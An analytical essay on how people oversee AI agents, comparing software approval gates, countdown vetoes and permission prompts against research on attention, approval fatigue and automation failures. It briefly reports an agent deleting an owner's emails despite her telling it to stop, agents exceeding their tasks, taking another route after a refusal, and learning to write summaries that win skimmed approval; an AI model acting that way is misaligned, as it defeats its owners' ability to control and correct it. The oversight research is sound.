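A gate is software outside the model that holds a command until the right condition is met, whatever the model remembers or believes. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", while instructions in a prompt affect what the model tries to do but not what the software allows. A UT Austin lecture slide describes limits on which files and networks an agent can reach in similar terms: "Enforced by the OS, not by good intentions."

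OpenClaw already had an ask-first gate in February 2026. According to *Exec Approvals*, OpenClaw's documentation from that month, an owner could require approval before every command on the host computer, and the software treated a request as denied if nobody answered before the timeout. With that setting on, the first deletion command would have waited for Yue's approval even though the model no longer had her instruction.

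Yue's setting for the approval gate is not publicly known, and the gate may have been off. By May 2026, at least, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* described running commands without approval, called "YOLO mode", as the default.

An owner can also switch on a gate that still lets through many actions they did not mean to allow. In the February version, the list of allowed commands identified programs by their location on the computer and did not distinguish between the things a program could do. An owner who clicked "Always allow" when the agent wanted to search the mail could have also allowed the same program to delete it. The later version lets owners restrict the details of a command as well as the program.

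Enforced gates can also fail. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that approval pauses and cancellations in common agent frameworks sometimes let actions through.

Notice-then-act needs a gate as much as ask-first does. If the model has only an instruction to announce each deletion and wait ten minutes, compaction can erase that instruction, as it erased Yue's request. The software has to hold the command, run the clock and cancel the command if the owner objects. It should also accept an objection without requiring exact words, which is a good reason to put a large button under the notice.

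### Does a countdown discourage thinking?

Even if the clock and the button both work, a short veto period that pushes people into snap judgements may be a bad design. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, a 2018 guide for diplomats, Noel Sharkey makes this objection to weapons that pick a target and give a human limited time to veto the attack.

Sharkey draws on the psychological distinction between fast, automatic reasoning and slower deliberation. Deliberation needs attention and memory, and stress or pressure to decide quickly easily disrupts it. People reasoning automatically settle on one interpretation, suppress doubt and ignore evidence that isn't in view. Someone who glances at a man firing a rifle may take him for a hostile fighter, when a look around would show that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats. An operator with little time to veto is likely to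 accept whatever the computer suggests. Sharkey blames the demand for fast vetoes for errors such as those made with the US Army's Patriot missile system in the Iraq war, which shot down a British and an American aircraft and killed three airmen.

The example with the five-minute window used a fixed chance of 0.5 that the owner would recognise a bad action. If Sharkey is right, that chance falls as the window shrinks, so the example overstated how much protection a short countdown gives. A short window would make the owner both less likely to see the notice and worse at judging the action.

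The estimate of ten seconds for deciding was also optimistic. Ten seconds is enough for an owner who trusts the agent's description of the 200 emails, but checking the subject lines at two seconds each would take 400 seconds, longer than the whole five-minute window.

Sharkey also rejects a design in which the program selects a target and a human must approve it, because people come to trust the computer's choice and stop looking for evidence against it. But he sees a further problem with the veto. The attack goes ahead unless somebody intervenes, which undermines the presumptions in humanitarian law that protect civilians. An inbox doesn't need the standards of a battlefield, but both problems with the veto apply there in a milder form. People make poor decisions in haste, and most assume that their emails will stay where they are until they say otherwise.

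The simplest fix is to give people more time to veto. A weapon's operator may have only seconds because an attack is under way, but an agent handling old newsletters can wait until tomorrow, and a day's notice removes almost all of the time pressure.

The facts can also change between the notice and the action. A client might answer an old thread an hour after the notice goes out, and the agent would then delete a live conversation. The agent should delete only the listed messages that haven't changed since the notice. OpenClaw's May documentation describes a similar safeguard, in which the software tries to detect whether a script file has changed since the owner approved it and refuses to run the file if it detects a change.

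Another reply is to start with a small batch. The agent could delete five emails, show the owner which ones, and wait before deleting the rest. The owner can then judge a result instead of a description, and the loss is small if something has gone wrong.

Splitting an action into batches can also give the owner more chances to object. The five-minute window discussed above gives a 28.5% chance of an effective veto. If the agent announces a mistaken deletion of 200 emails once, the owner loses 143 of them on average. If it announces ten batches of 20, waits five minutes before each and stops at the first objection, the average loss is about 48. This assumes that the owner is equally likely to object to every batch, which is optimistic because someone who is asleep for the first notice will probably be asleep for the next. Ten notices are also more tiresome to read than one.

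How much a first batch reveals depends on the kind of mistake. Yue's agent should not have been deleting anything, so any five emails would have exposed the error. If the mistake is limited to ten important messages among 200, a random batch of five would include at least one of them only about 23% of the time. If the agent starts with the most obvious junk, the first batch may include none.

A third possibility is a clock that runs only while the owner is present. If the owner puts the phone away with four minutes left, the clock stops and resumes when they come back. Some agents that operate a web browser have a "watch mode" based on a similar idea. Pausing the clock answers much of Sharkey's complaint about silence, because an absent owner's silence no longer lets the action go ahead. While the owner is away, the agent behaves as if it were ask-first.

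The software still needs a way to tell whether the owner is present. An unlocked phone is weak evidence, since its owner may be watching a film on it. A button marked "I'm watching" is better evidence, but it gives the owner one more thing to press. Presence alone would not have been enough for Yue, who was there the whole time, telling the agent to stop.

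## How quickly do people notice and answer a machine's notice?

The 217-second example assumed that an owner takes three minutes to notice a message from an agent, but in practice the delay varies widely. A driver who hears an alarm usually responds within a few seconds, while someone who receives an email can take half an hour to look at it. Most of the careful measurements come from cars, phones and offices, so designers of notices for AI agents have to rely on those.

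### Seconds at the wheel

Takeover time is how long a driver takes to brake, steer or press a button after a self-driving car signals them to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 129 studies with 4,556 participants, almost all of them in driving simulators. The studies produced 520 mean takeover times, one for each group of drivers in each condition. These means averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

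The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and used about 20 seconds of it. Drivers respond more slowly when they have more time. In experiments that compared a short deadline with a long one, they took 1.35 seconds longer on average with the long one. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they want to. A driver with time to spare may check the mirrors or adjust the seat first. Similarly, someone who has an hour to stop an email agent has no reason to look at the notice immediately.

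Emergency experiments are therefore a poor guide to how people respond when nothing is urgent. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over during ordinary motorway driving in a simulator. Drivers responded more slowly, and their times varied more, when they were reading a newspaper than when they were watching the automation. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). They received a request about every minute, so a driver who has had no request for an hour might be slower.

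Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiments to find out what makes people faster or slower:

| Change | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Having closed eyes instead of staying alert | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Hearing or feeling the request instead of only seeing it | 1.41 seconds shorter |
| Taking over for the second time instead of the first | 1.00 second shorter |
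| Being able to anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds shorter |

The figures for closed eyes, sound, vibration and anticipation each come from five or fewer studies. Still, it makes sense that practice helps, and it would be easy to let new users of an agent practice stopping an announced action.

### Who gets left out of the average?

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times are typically skewed, with some drivers taking much longer than the rest. Suppose that response times in some task average six seconds, with a standard deviation of four, and follow a lognormal distribution, as such data often do. A six-second window would then be too short 38% of the time, and covering 99% of responses would require about 20.5 seconds.

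Even this calculation leaves out people who never respond. Zhang and colleagues note that drivers sometimes failed to react, and that the reported means exclude them. This is a serious gap for anyone designing an announcement, because an agent would go ahead when these people didn't respond.

Real cars can also warn drivers too late for anyone to respond in time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes tests of two cars in situations where they drifted out of their lanes. On average, one car asked the driver to take over 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Even the fastest group average in Zhang's collection, 0.69 seconds, would have been too slow.

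Liang and colleagues report that outcomes improve when a warning gives drivers more time than they need, but get worse if the wait becomes unnecessarily long. A driver who gets a request very early may take it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long the particular driver will need and add a buffer. An agent could similarly allow more time when its owner's calendar shows a meeting. A notice sent a week ahead may need a reminder, because the owner could read it and then forget it.

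People may respond quickly but badly. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) mentions an experiment in which some drivers hit the brake but could do nothing else to avoid a collision. An email agent is simpler to stop, since one working button can be enough.

### Minutes on a phone

An agent's notice will often arrive while its owner is doing something else. Pielot, Church and de Oliveira (2014), in *An In-Situ Study of Mobile Phone Notifications*, logged the notifications on 15 people's Android phones for a week. The participants received about 65 a day. The median delay before they viewed a message from a chat app was 6.6 minutes on weekdays and 3.5 minutes at weekends. The weekend median for email was 27.7 minutes.

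A five-minute countdown sent as a chat message on a weekday would typically have run out before the owner looked. A countdown emailed on a Saturday would have had to last almost half an hour to give an even chance that someone would see it.

These delays are approximate. The software counted a notification as viewed when the owner opened the phone's list of pending notifications, even if they didn't read that notification. It could also overestimate the delay if the owner had already read the email on a computer. The researchers discarded the data of 12 volunteers who did not meet the study's requirements, so the remaining 15 may have been more conscientious than most people.

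Putting the phone on silent did not slow people down, perhaps because they kept checking it anyway. In their diaries, participants often said they answered chat messages quickly because somebody was waiting. One wanted to comfort a sad sister. An AI agent can send its notices through the same chat app, as Yue's did, but few people will feel rude for keeping it waiting.

In a larger study, *Dismissed! A Detailed Exploration of How Mobile Phone Users Handle Push Notifications*, Pielot, Vradi and Park (2018) analysed 794,525 notifications from 278 people in Spain. People opened the app after about 64% of individual chat messages, but after only 15% of emails and 16% of notices from apps that don't connect people with each other, such as file storage and security tools. They attended to this last group of notices quickly, but mostly by dismissing them.

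The other 84% were not all missed. Someone can read "Backup complete" and rightly do nothing, and some notifications disappear from a phone because the owner dealt with them on another device. But a user who swipes away "Deleting 200 old emails at three" may have agreed to the deletion, or may have cleared the notice along with six others without reading any of them.

### What an interruption costs

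Office workers also leave many notices for later. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, tracked 27 people at Microsoft for two weeks. After 41% of email alerts, they switched to their email within 15 seconds. After the rest, they took an average of seven and a half minutes. With instant messages, they switched within 15 seconds after 71% of alerts.

A second study at the company, *Notifications and Awareness* (Iqbal and Horvitz, 2010), followed 20 people whose email program showed a small pop-up for about seven seconds. Sixteen of them switched to their email because of the pop-up about a quarter of the time, and the other four never did so within a minute. Many said they could decide from the sender and subject whether a message could wait. An agent should therefore put the most important consequence in the first line of a notice, since its owner may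 read only that line.

Answering at once has a drawback too, because it delays other work. In the 2007 study, people who turned to an email alert took about nine and a half minutes to return to any of the programs they had left. Those who had switched immediately then needed another sixteen and a half minutes, on average, to get back to where they had been in their work. Some of this time was productive, since they often answered other messages. After about a quarter of alerts, they took more than two hours to resume work in the window they had been using.

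Frequent notices from an agent could therefore take up much more of its owner's time than reading them does. Turning them off may not solve the problem. When the participants in the 2010 study disabled email notifications for a week, 12 checked their email less often, but the other eight checked it more. Of the 18 who answered the final survey, 17 wanted the notifications back. An owner who gets no notices from an agent may likewise keep stopping work to check what it has done.

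### Why watching a reliable machine dulls attention

Someone who has promised to watch an agent for the next hour should be able to respond faster than someone whose phone is in a bag. But people find it hard to keep watching for something that rarely happens.

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth showed that people miss more signals the longer they watch for them. The Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines late in a watch, so he had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank clock face in small steps. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps at once, which happened only now and then. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

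Constant reliability makes the problem worse when the person has other work. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while automation monitored the engines. People caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four fifths when it kept changing. People whose only task was to watch the engines did very well. An owner who monitors an agent while writing a report has a harder job, more like that of the people with several tasks.

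People who notice a problem may still not understand it. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995), people did a navigation task with an expert system. Depending on the condition, the system only gave advice, acted with the person's consent, acted unless the person vetoed it, or decided everything itself. Then the system failed, and people had to decide alone.

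People with poorer situation awareness, or grasp of what was going on, took longer to decide after the failure. Those who kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from working through a problem to passively taking in someone else's solution. An owner who has sorted part of an inbox by hand will probably understand a deletion notice better than one who has only watched the agent sort it.

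A good notice removes some of the need for vigilance because it can get the owner's attention with a sound, such as a phone's ring, whereas Mackworth's pointer made its double jumps silently. This advantage fades if the phone rings equally loudly for every action. If an agent sends 20 notices a day and one in 200 announces a mistaken action, the owner will get a bad notice about once every ten days, and it will sound just like the rest.

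### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise an agent do less of the work themselves, so they get less practice at judging it. They also have to follow long, fast streams of plans and commands, which encourages them to take shortcuts. As the agent improves, they step in less often and become less prepared for the rare case that needs them.

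The last step comes from research on older automation. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating most of a job leaves the operator with the hardest parts and little practice at them. Mitchell and colleagues combine this with Endsley's work on awareness and research on complacency.

The evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite from AI agents is newer and thinner. It includes research in which experienced developers supervising coding agents tended to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and to assume that code was correct if it passed its tests. It also includes developers' descriptions of approving an agent's steps as stultifying. This is good evidence that people check agents superficially, but it doesn't show that the same people checked better before they started using agents, as the claim about degradation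 requires.

One early study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This finding adds little here, because writing an essay with help is quite different from deciding whether to stop an agent from deleting something.

People may adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues object that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person is supposed to authorise. This difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. Pilots have also had to supervise machines that act, though they have training that most owners of an email agent lack.

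Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether the overseer catches them. An agent that announces its actions could occasionally send a notice of an obviously bad deletion that it will not carry out. If the owner lets the countdown expire, their silence is weak evidence of approval, and the agent can switch to asking first. The owner should agree to such tests beforehand, and there should be few of them because each one uses up some of the owner's attention.

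Training agents on owners' responses creates another risk. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers train agents on approvals from tired people, the agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that win approval. Similarly, if a company counted every announced action that nobody stopped as a success, training could favour notices that nobody bothers to read.

### One owner, several agents

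Many people now run several agents at once, which makes it harder to give each one enough attention. Research on robots offers a simple way to estimate the limit. In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich defined a robot's neglect time as how long it can work well without attention, and its interaction time as how long a person needs to get it going again. The number of robots that one person can handle is then:

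*number of robots = neglect time / interaction time + 1*

If an agent can work alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one person can in theory run six. But this leaves the person no spare time, and it assumes that no two agents need attention at once. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, who studied the control of several drones, found that this kind of calculation overestimates how many one person can control because it ignores the time drones spend waiting for their operator. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another or hasn't noticed that it needs help.

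Under notice-then-act, a wait like this can use up the veto window. Suppose three agents post notices at the same moment, each with a five-minute window, and the owner needs two minutes to check each one. Five minutes is enough for any one of these notices alone, but an owner who starts immediately still finishes the third check after six minutes, a minute too late. If the owner takes two minutes to see the messages, they finish the second check too late as well.

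The two-minute estimate may also be too low when the agents are doing different jobs. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an overseer has to track an agent's goals, its plan and what it has already done. Someone who moves from an agent sorting email to one changing a payroll program has to recall all of this for the second agent. A shared queue would help if the software started each notice's countdown only after the owner had dealt with the previous one.

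### A minute to decide, in Iraq

Unlike a busy inbox owner, the Patriot missile crews of 2003 were trained, on duty and seated in front of their screens, but had very little time. The US Army's Patriot system can shoot down aircraft and missiles, either automatically or on its crew's command.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado as a missile homing in on radar and shot it down, killing both airmen. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The battery lacked some of its communications equipment, and the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed. The crew had trained to recognise general types of threat more than to spot false alarms.

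Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that the system appeared to have detected a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The order seemed preparatory, but the last chance to stop the launch was before the officer gave it.

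Sharkey blames such errors on the demand for fast vetoes. By the British account, though, the crew in the Tornado case chose to fire, so that case is closer to a hasty approval. The F/A-18 case fits Sharkey's explanation better, but a longer countdown would have helped only if the officer had known that a countdown was running.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. Both suited a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles at targets that Patriot defended. If the system had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a threat, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false.

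Patriot crews also spent most of their time waiting. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the system for the Army, recalls a general describing the job as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic. By comparison, Mackworth's volunteers were missing more double jumps after only half an hour.

### Ten days to answer, in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency gave people far more time to respond, but its system still failed. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide by itself that people had claimed benefits fraudulently. MiDAS compared their claims with wage records from employers. If the two did not match, it sent the person a questionnaire. If the person did not reply within ten days, it ruled that they had committed fraud. The agency could then demand the benefits back, along with a penalty of four times the amount.

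Some of the mismatches came from how MiDAS calculated weekly wages. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS could spread them evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the weeks when they had no work.

People can easily correct this mistake if they hear about it. But MiDAS posted many questionnaires to online agency accounts, which people had little reason to open after their benefits ended. Some claims were years old, and letters went to people's former addresses. Many first learned of the accusation when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages. When the agency later reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated findings, it reversed about 93% of them. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit over the system.

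Ten days is almost 4,000 times as long as the 217 seconds in the inbox example, but even twenty days would have done little more for someone who never opened the account. The Patriot crews were present but had too little time and information. Many people in Michigan had plenty of time but did not know they needed to act.

A website can record whether anyone has logged in since a notice went up. The agency could have held each case until the person opened the questionnaire, and phoned those who didn't open it. An email agent could similarly start its countdown only when its owner opens the notice, which is a simpler version of the clock that pauses while the owner is away.

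## Do people check what they are asked to approve?

Asking first avoids the problem in Michigan, because an agent that needs an answer can't treat an unread message as consent. How well asking protects the owner then depends mainly on how likely they are to recognise a bad action. If people click "Allow" without checking, they are unlikely to notice one, and asking does little except create a record that they agreed.

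### Thirty pilots, eight descents

In the 1990s, aviation planners expected air traffic controllers to start sending instructions to aircraft as digital messages. Cockpit computers could load such an instruction, called a clearance, directly into the aircraft's automated systems, so the pilot would only need to consent to it.

*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested how well this consent would work by asking 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to clearances. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or step in. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the machine go ahead, especially when they were short of time.

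*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), an earlier paper on the same research, divides these conflicts into two types. In a goal conflict, the clearance is wrong. It may break another restriction on the flight or be impossible to follow, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine but the automation carries it out badly. The automation may do less or more than the pilot expects, or do the job in a way the pilot doesn't want.

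The pilots did worst on implementation conflicts, and they were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected. In Olson's example from the 757, the flight computer deletes all the altitude restrictions stored for the descent when a pilot enters a new landing runway. The designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing in the opposite direction, which calls for a new descent. But if the controller has only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway, the old restrictions still apply, and a pilot who correctly accepts the change can break one without knowing that the computer has deleted it.

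An extra change made by the automation is hard to notice because pilots in automated cockpits mostly look at particular displays to confirm what they expect. A pilot who has just changed the runway checks the runway, sees the right one and moves on. That check would reveal if the automation had done too little, but to find an extra change, the pilot has to think of it before looking.

Poor displays made this worse. Nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened a page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. Loading clearances automatically also made pilots less aware of what their aircraft was doing and less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft climbed, some tried to fix an autopilot that was working correctly.

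Experience and distrust of the automation didn't help pilots much. Those with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft did worst, perhaps because they had forgotten some of their training but not yet learned enough from flying. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) also reports that pilots did worse if they had high trust in air traffic control or low trust in the automation. The result for low trust in the automation is surprising, but pilots who distrust it still have to know where to look.

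The same thing could easily happen with email. Suppose an agent asks to archive 200 messages from a finished project, and its command also removes them from a folder that colleagues share. The owner agrees with the goal, approves the request and later sees the tidy inbox they expected, so they have no reason to check the shared folder.

Every descent in the experiment contained a conflict, so pilots met far more conflicts than they would in normal work. They could be worse at detecting conflicts when these are rare, though they may also take more care on a real flight.

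Most of the 206 airline pilots surveyed in *Automation management strategies* still strongly preferred management by consent, usually because it gave them control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short or workload was high, so time pressure makes pilots less keen to be asked for consent as well as worse at giving it.

### Clicking through before AI agents

Computer users often overlooked or misunderstood requests for consent long before AI agents. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) studied the lists of permissions that Android phones then showed before installing an app. It surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In each group, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Only 3% of the survey group correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed, and 42% of the laboratory group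 did not know that permissions existed.

But a fifth of the laboratory group could describe a time when they had cancelled an installation because of its permissions. Felt and colleagues suggested that people who do read permission screens could protect others by writing about bad apps in reviews. When an agent asks its owner to approve a command, there are no other readers to warn the owner.

Habit explains some of the inattention. Böhme and Köpsell's *Trained to accept?* (2010) describes an experiment that showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool different versions of a consent dialog. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Polite wording and buttons that made the choice look voluntary reduced acceptance. People seemed to be responding to a familiar kind of box, and an agent that shows its owner the same box a hundred times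 a day gives them many chances to form the same habit.

These older studies don't apply perfectly to AI agents. Anyone who refused an Android permission in 2011 had to do without the app, whereas if a user refuses an agent's command, the agent may just try another way.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a direct test of permission prompts for a coding agent. Anthropic published it when announcing that an automated reviewer would replace most of these prompts by default.

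A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

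Only 143 testers refused the command, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that the reviewer allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
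| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated reviewer missed, about 5%. Requiring approval from both the reviewer and a person would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands instead of 89.0%, but people would have had to answer a prompt for every command the reviewer allowed.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would cause such a decline, but some of it could also arise because people who click quickly may get through more prompts. Fatigue cannot be the whole problem, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

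The experiment is a poor guide to how often developers would protect their own company's database, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose. They might reasonably have decided that wiping a disposable environment would hurt nobody, and being paid to finish a task gave them a reason to keep clicking. However, they knew that someone was evaluating them, and the command was clearly dangerous, unlike the subtle conflicts that the pilots missed. Developers with something at stake may well do much better, but they would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands to match the reviewer.

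Anthropic was also comparing people with its own product, and the headline result doesn't account for false alarms. A reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Auto mode doesn't block everything; at Gusto, one of the companies using it, about 10% of sessions include a block. But this figure doesn't measure how many of the blocks were necessary.

Anthropic's data from real work show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

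Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constantly asking people to click "OK" will not keep them safe, but points out that the reviewer still misses 11% of the dangerous commands.

This weakens the case for making an agent stop and wait every time, but it doesn't make notice-then-act safer than ask-first for the same request and the same reader. Someone who glances at a dangerous command and approves it would probably also glance at a notice and let the countdown run out, if they saw the notice at all.

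### 3% of commands, 39% of plans

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts and 39% of the plans the agent shows them for approval. Anthropic sees the gap as a sign that people examine plans more carefully than individual commands. That is probably true, but the gap could exist even if people examined plans no more carefully.

Most commands, such as reading a file or running a test, are harmless. If 0.1% of commands deserved refusal, a perfect judge would refuse only those, and a user who refused 3% would be too strict. The refusal rate alone therefore can't show whether a user is careful.

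A plan also covers many actions. If a user objects to each action with probability 0.03, independently of the others, the chance that they object to at least one of *n* actions is:

*1 − 0.97ⁿ*

With 16 actions, this comes to about 39%, so a user could reject plans at the observed rate without checking each step more carefully.

People may also have different reasons for refusing. Someone can reject a safe plan because they would rather solve the problem another way, but few people have strong opinions about a command that lists the files in a folder. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about their permission decisions. They recommend that agents let users distinguish refusing one action from rejecting a whole approach.

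Many prompts never appear because users have turned them off. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a standing rule to allow some shell commands. Many of these rules allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which can do almost anything on the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The 3% refusal rate therefore covers only the prompts users had left on.

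The plan figure shows that users often say no to an agent when the question is about something they understand and have an opinion on. A general unwillingness to refuse therefore does not explain the low refusal rate.

Permission prompts often don't include such a question. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the actions were approved automatically, often because users had chosen a mode that skips prompts rather than answer hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows everything the script does. Like the pilots, the user agrees with the goal but cannot see how the machine will carry it out.

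These reports show two ways ask-first can fail even though the software works as designed. They all involve damage, so we can't use them to estimate how often a prompt prevented it.

### Why did people's own rules protect them least?

One possible remedy is to let people decide in advance, when nobody is rushing them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant that attempted 18 actions during a day of email, travel and errands. Eleven were needed for the user's requests, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

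One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, the model never blocked an action itself. The third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

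| | Approve every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |
| Excessive actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Excessive actions stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The standing rules did the least to stop the assistant from going too far, mainly because most of them only required it to ask first. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked.

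But a rule that requires the agent to ask should be no worse than asking every time. This group's whole shortfall came from how they answered the prompts. If they had approved requests at the first group's 40% rate, their rules would have stopped about 61% of excessive actions, slightly more than asking about every action did. It is unclear why they approved requests so much more often.

Anyone who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, which would remove the strictest people from the approval figures. This can't explain the result, though, because 60% of all the excessive actions in this group went ahead, counting those that "allow" and "never" settled automatically. Yan's experiment can't show the cause. Perhaps people who had already chosen "ask" felt that they had dealt with the risk, or judged each request by its category and forgot to compare it with the task.

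Some of these approvals were not really mistakes. Yan counted an action as excessive if the task did not call for it, but most people in every group were happy for the assistant to phone the airport to confirm the flight. Many travellers might also welcome $12 insurance. Excluding the airport call, the approval rates are still 32% for the first group and 61% for the third. Reading private messages is harder to defend as a welcome extra, yet 74% of people in the third group who got a prompt about it approved, compared with 35% in the first.

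No real money or messages were involved, and the day lasted only a few minutes. Yan also added participants to the standing-rules group after the main recruitment, although the original random sample gave a similar result. The difference between standing rules and automated review was less certain than that between standing rules and approving every action.

A "never" rule would have worked well in at least one category, private information, because both actions there were excessive and blocking them would have lost nothing useful. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants did not know what would come up that day, and "ask" must have looked like the cautious option. Yan recommends showing people examples of the prompts that "ask" will produce, and suggesting narrower rules as the agent learns more, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient.

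Learning rules from past approvals is also risky. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If an agent turned ten approvals from a tired user into a permanent "allow" rule, it would keep taking an action the user may not want.

Participants in all three groups reported high control, so users' reports of feeling in control don't establish that a company's prompts protect them.

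### Asking less often

The obvious way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic's figures support this for long sessions, because testers refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts than at the start.

Yan's experiment suggests that showing people fewer prompts is not enough to make them reject excessive actions. People with automated review saw 10 prompts instead of 18 and spent about 12 seconds on each instead of 8, but they still approved slightly more of the excessive actions. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so cutting prompts would probably help more with an agent that would otherwise ask hundreds of times a day.

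Filtering can also give owners more reason to read the remaining prompts. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a reviewer allows 99% of the harmless ones and refers the other 1% to the owner. If it also refers the harmful one, the owner sees about 11 requests, one of them harmful, instead of 1,000. But if the reviewer allows the harmful action, the owner never gets a chance to refuse it.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to replace approving actions with watching the agent, but people find it hard to watch a reliable machine for long.

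For reversible actions, Yan suggests replacing the question with a short countdown during which the user can cancel, and an option to undo the action afterwards. The agent would then announce some actions instead of asking permission for them, which would leave users fewer questions to answer, but Yan did not test the idea.

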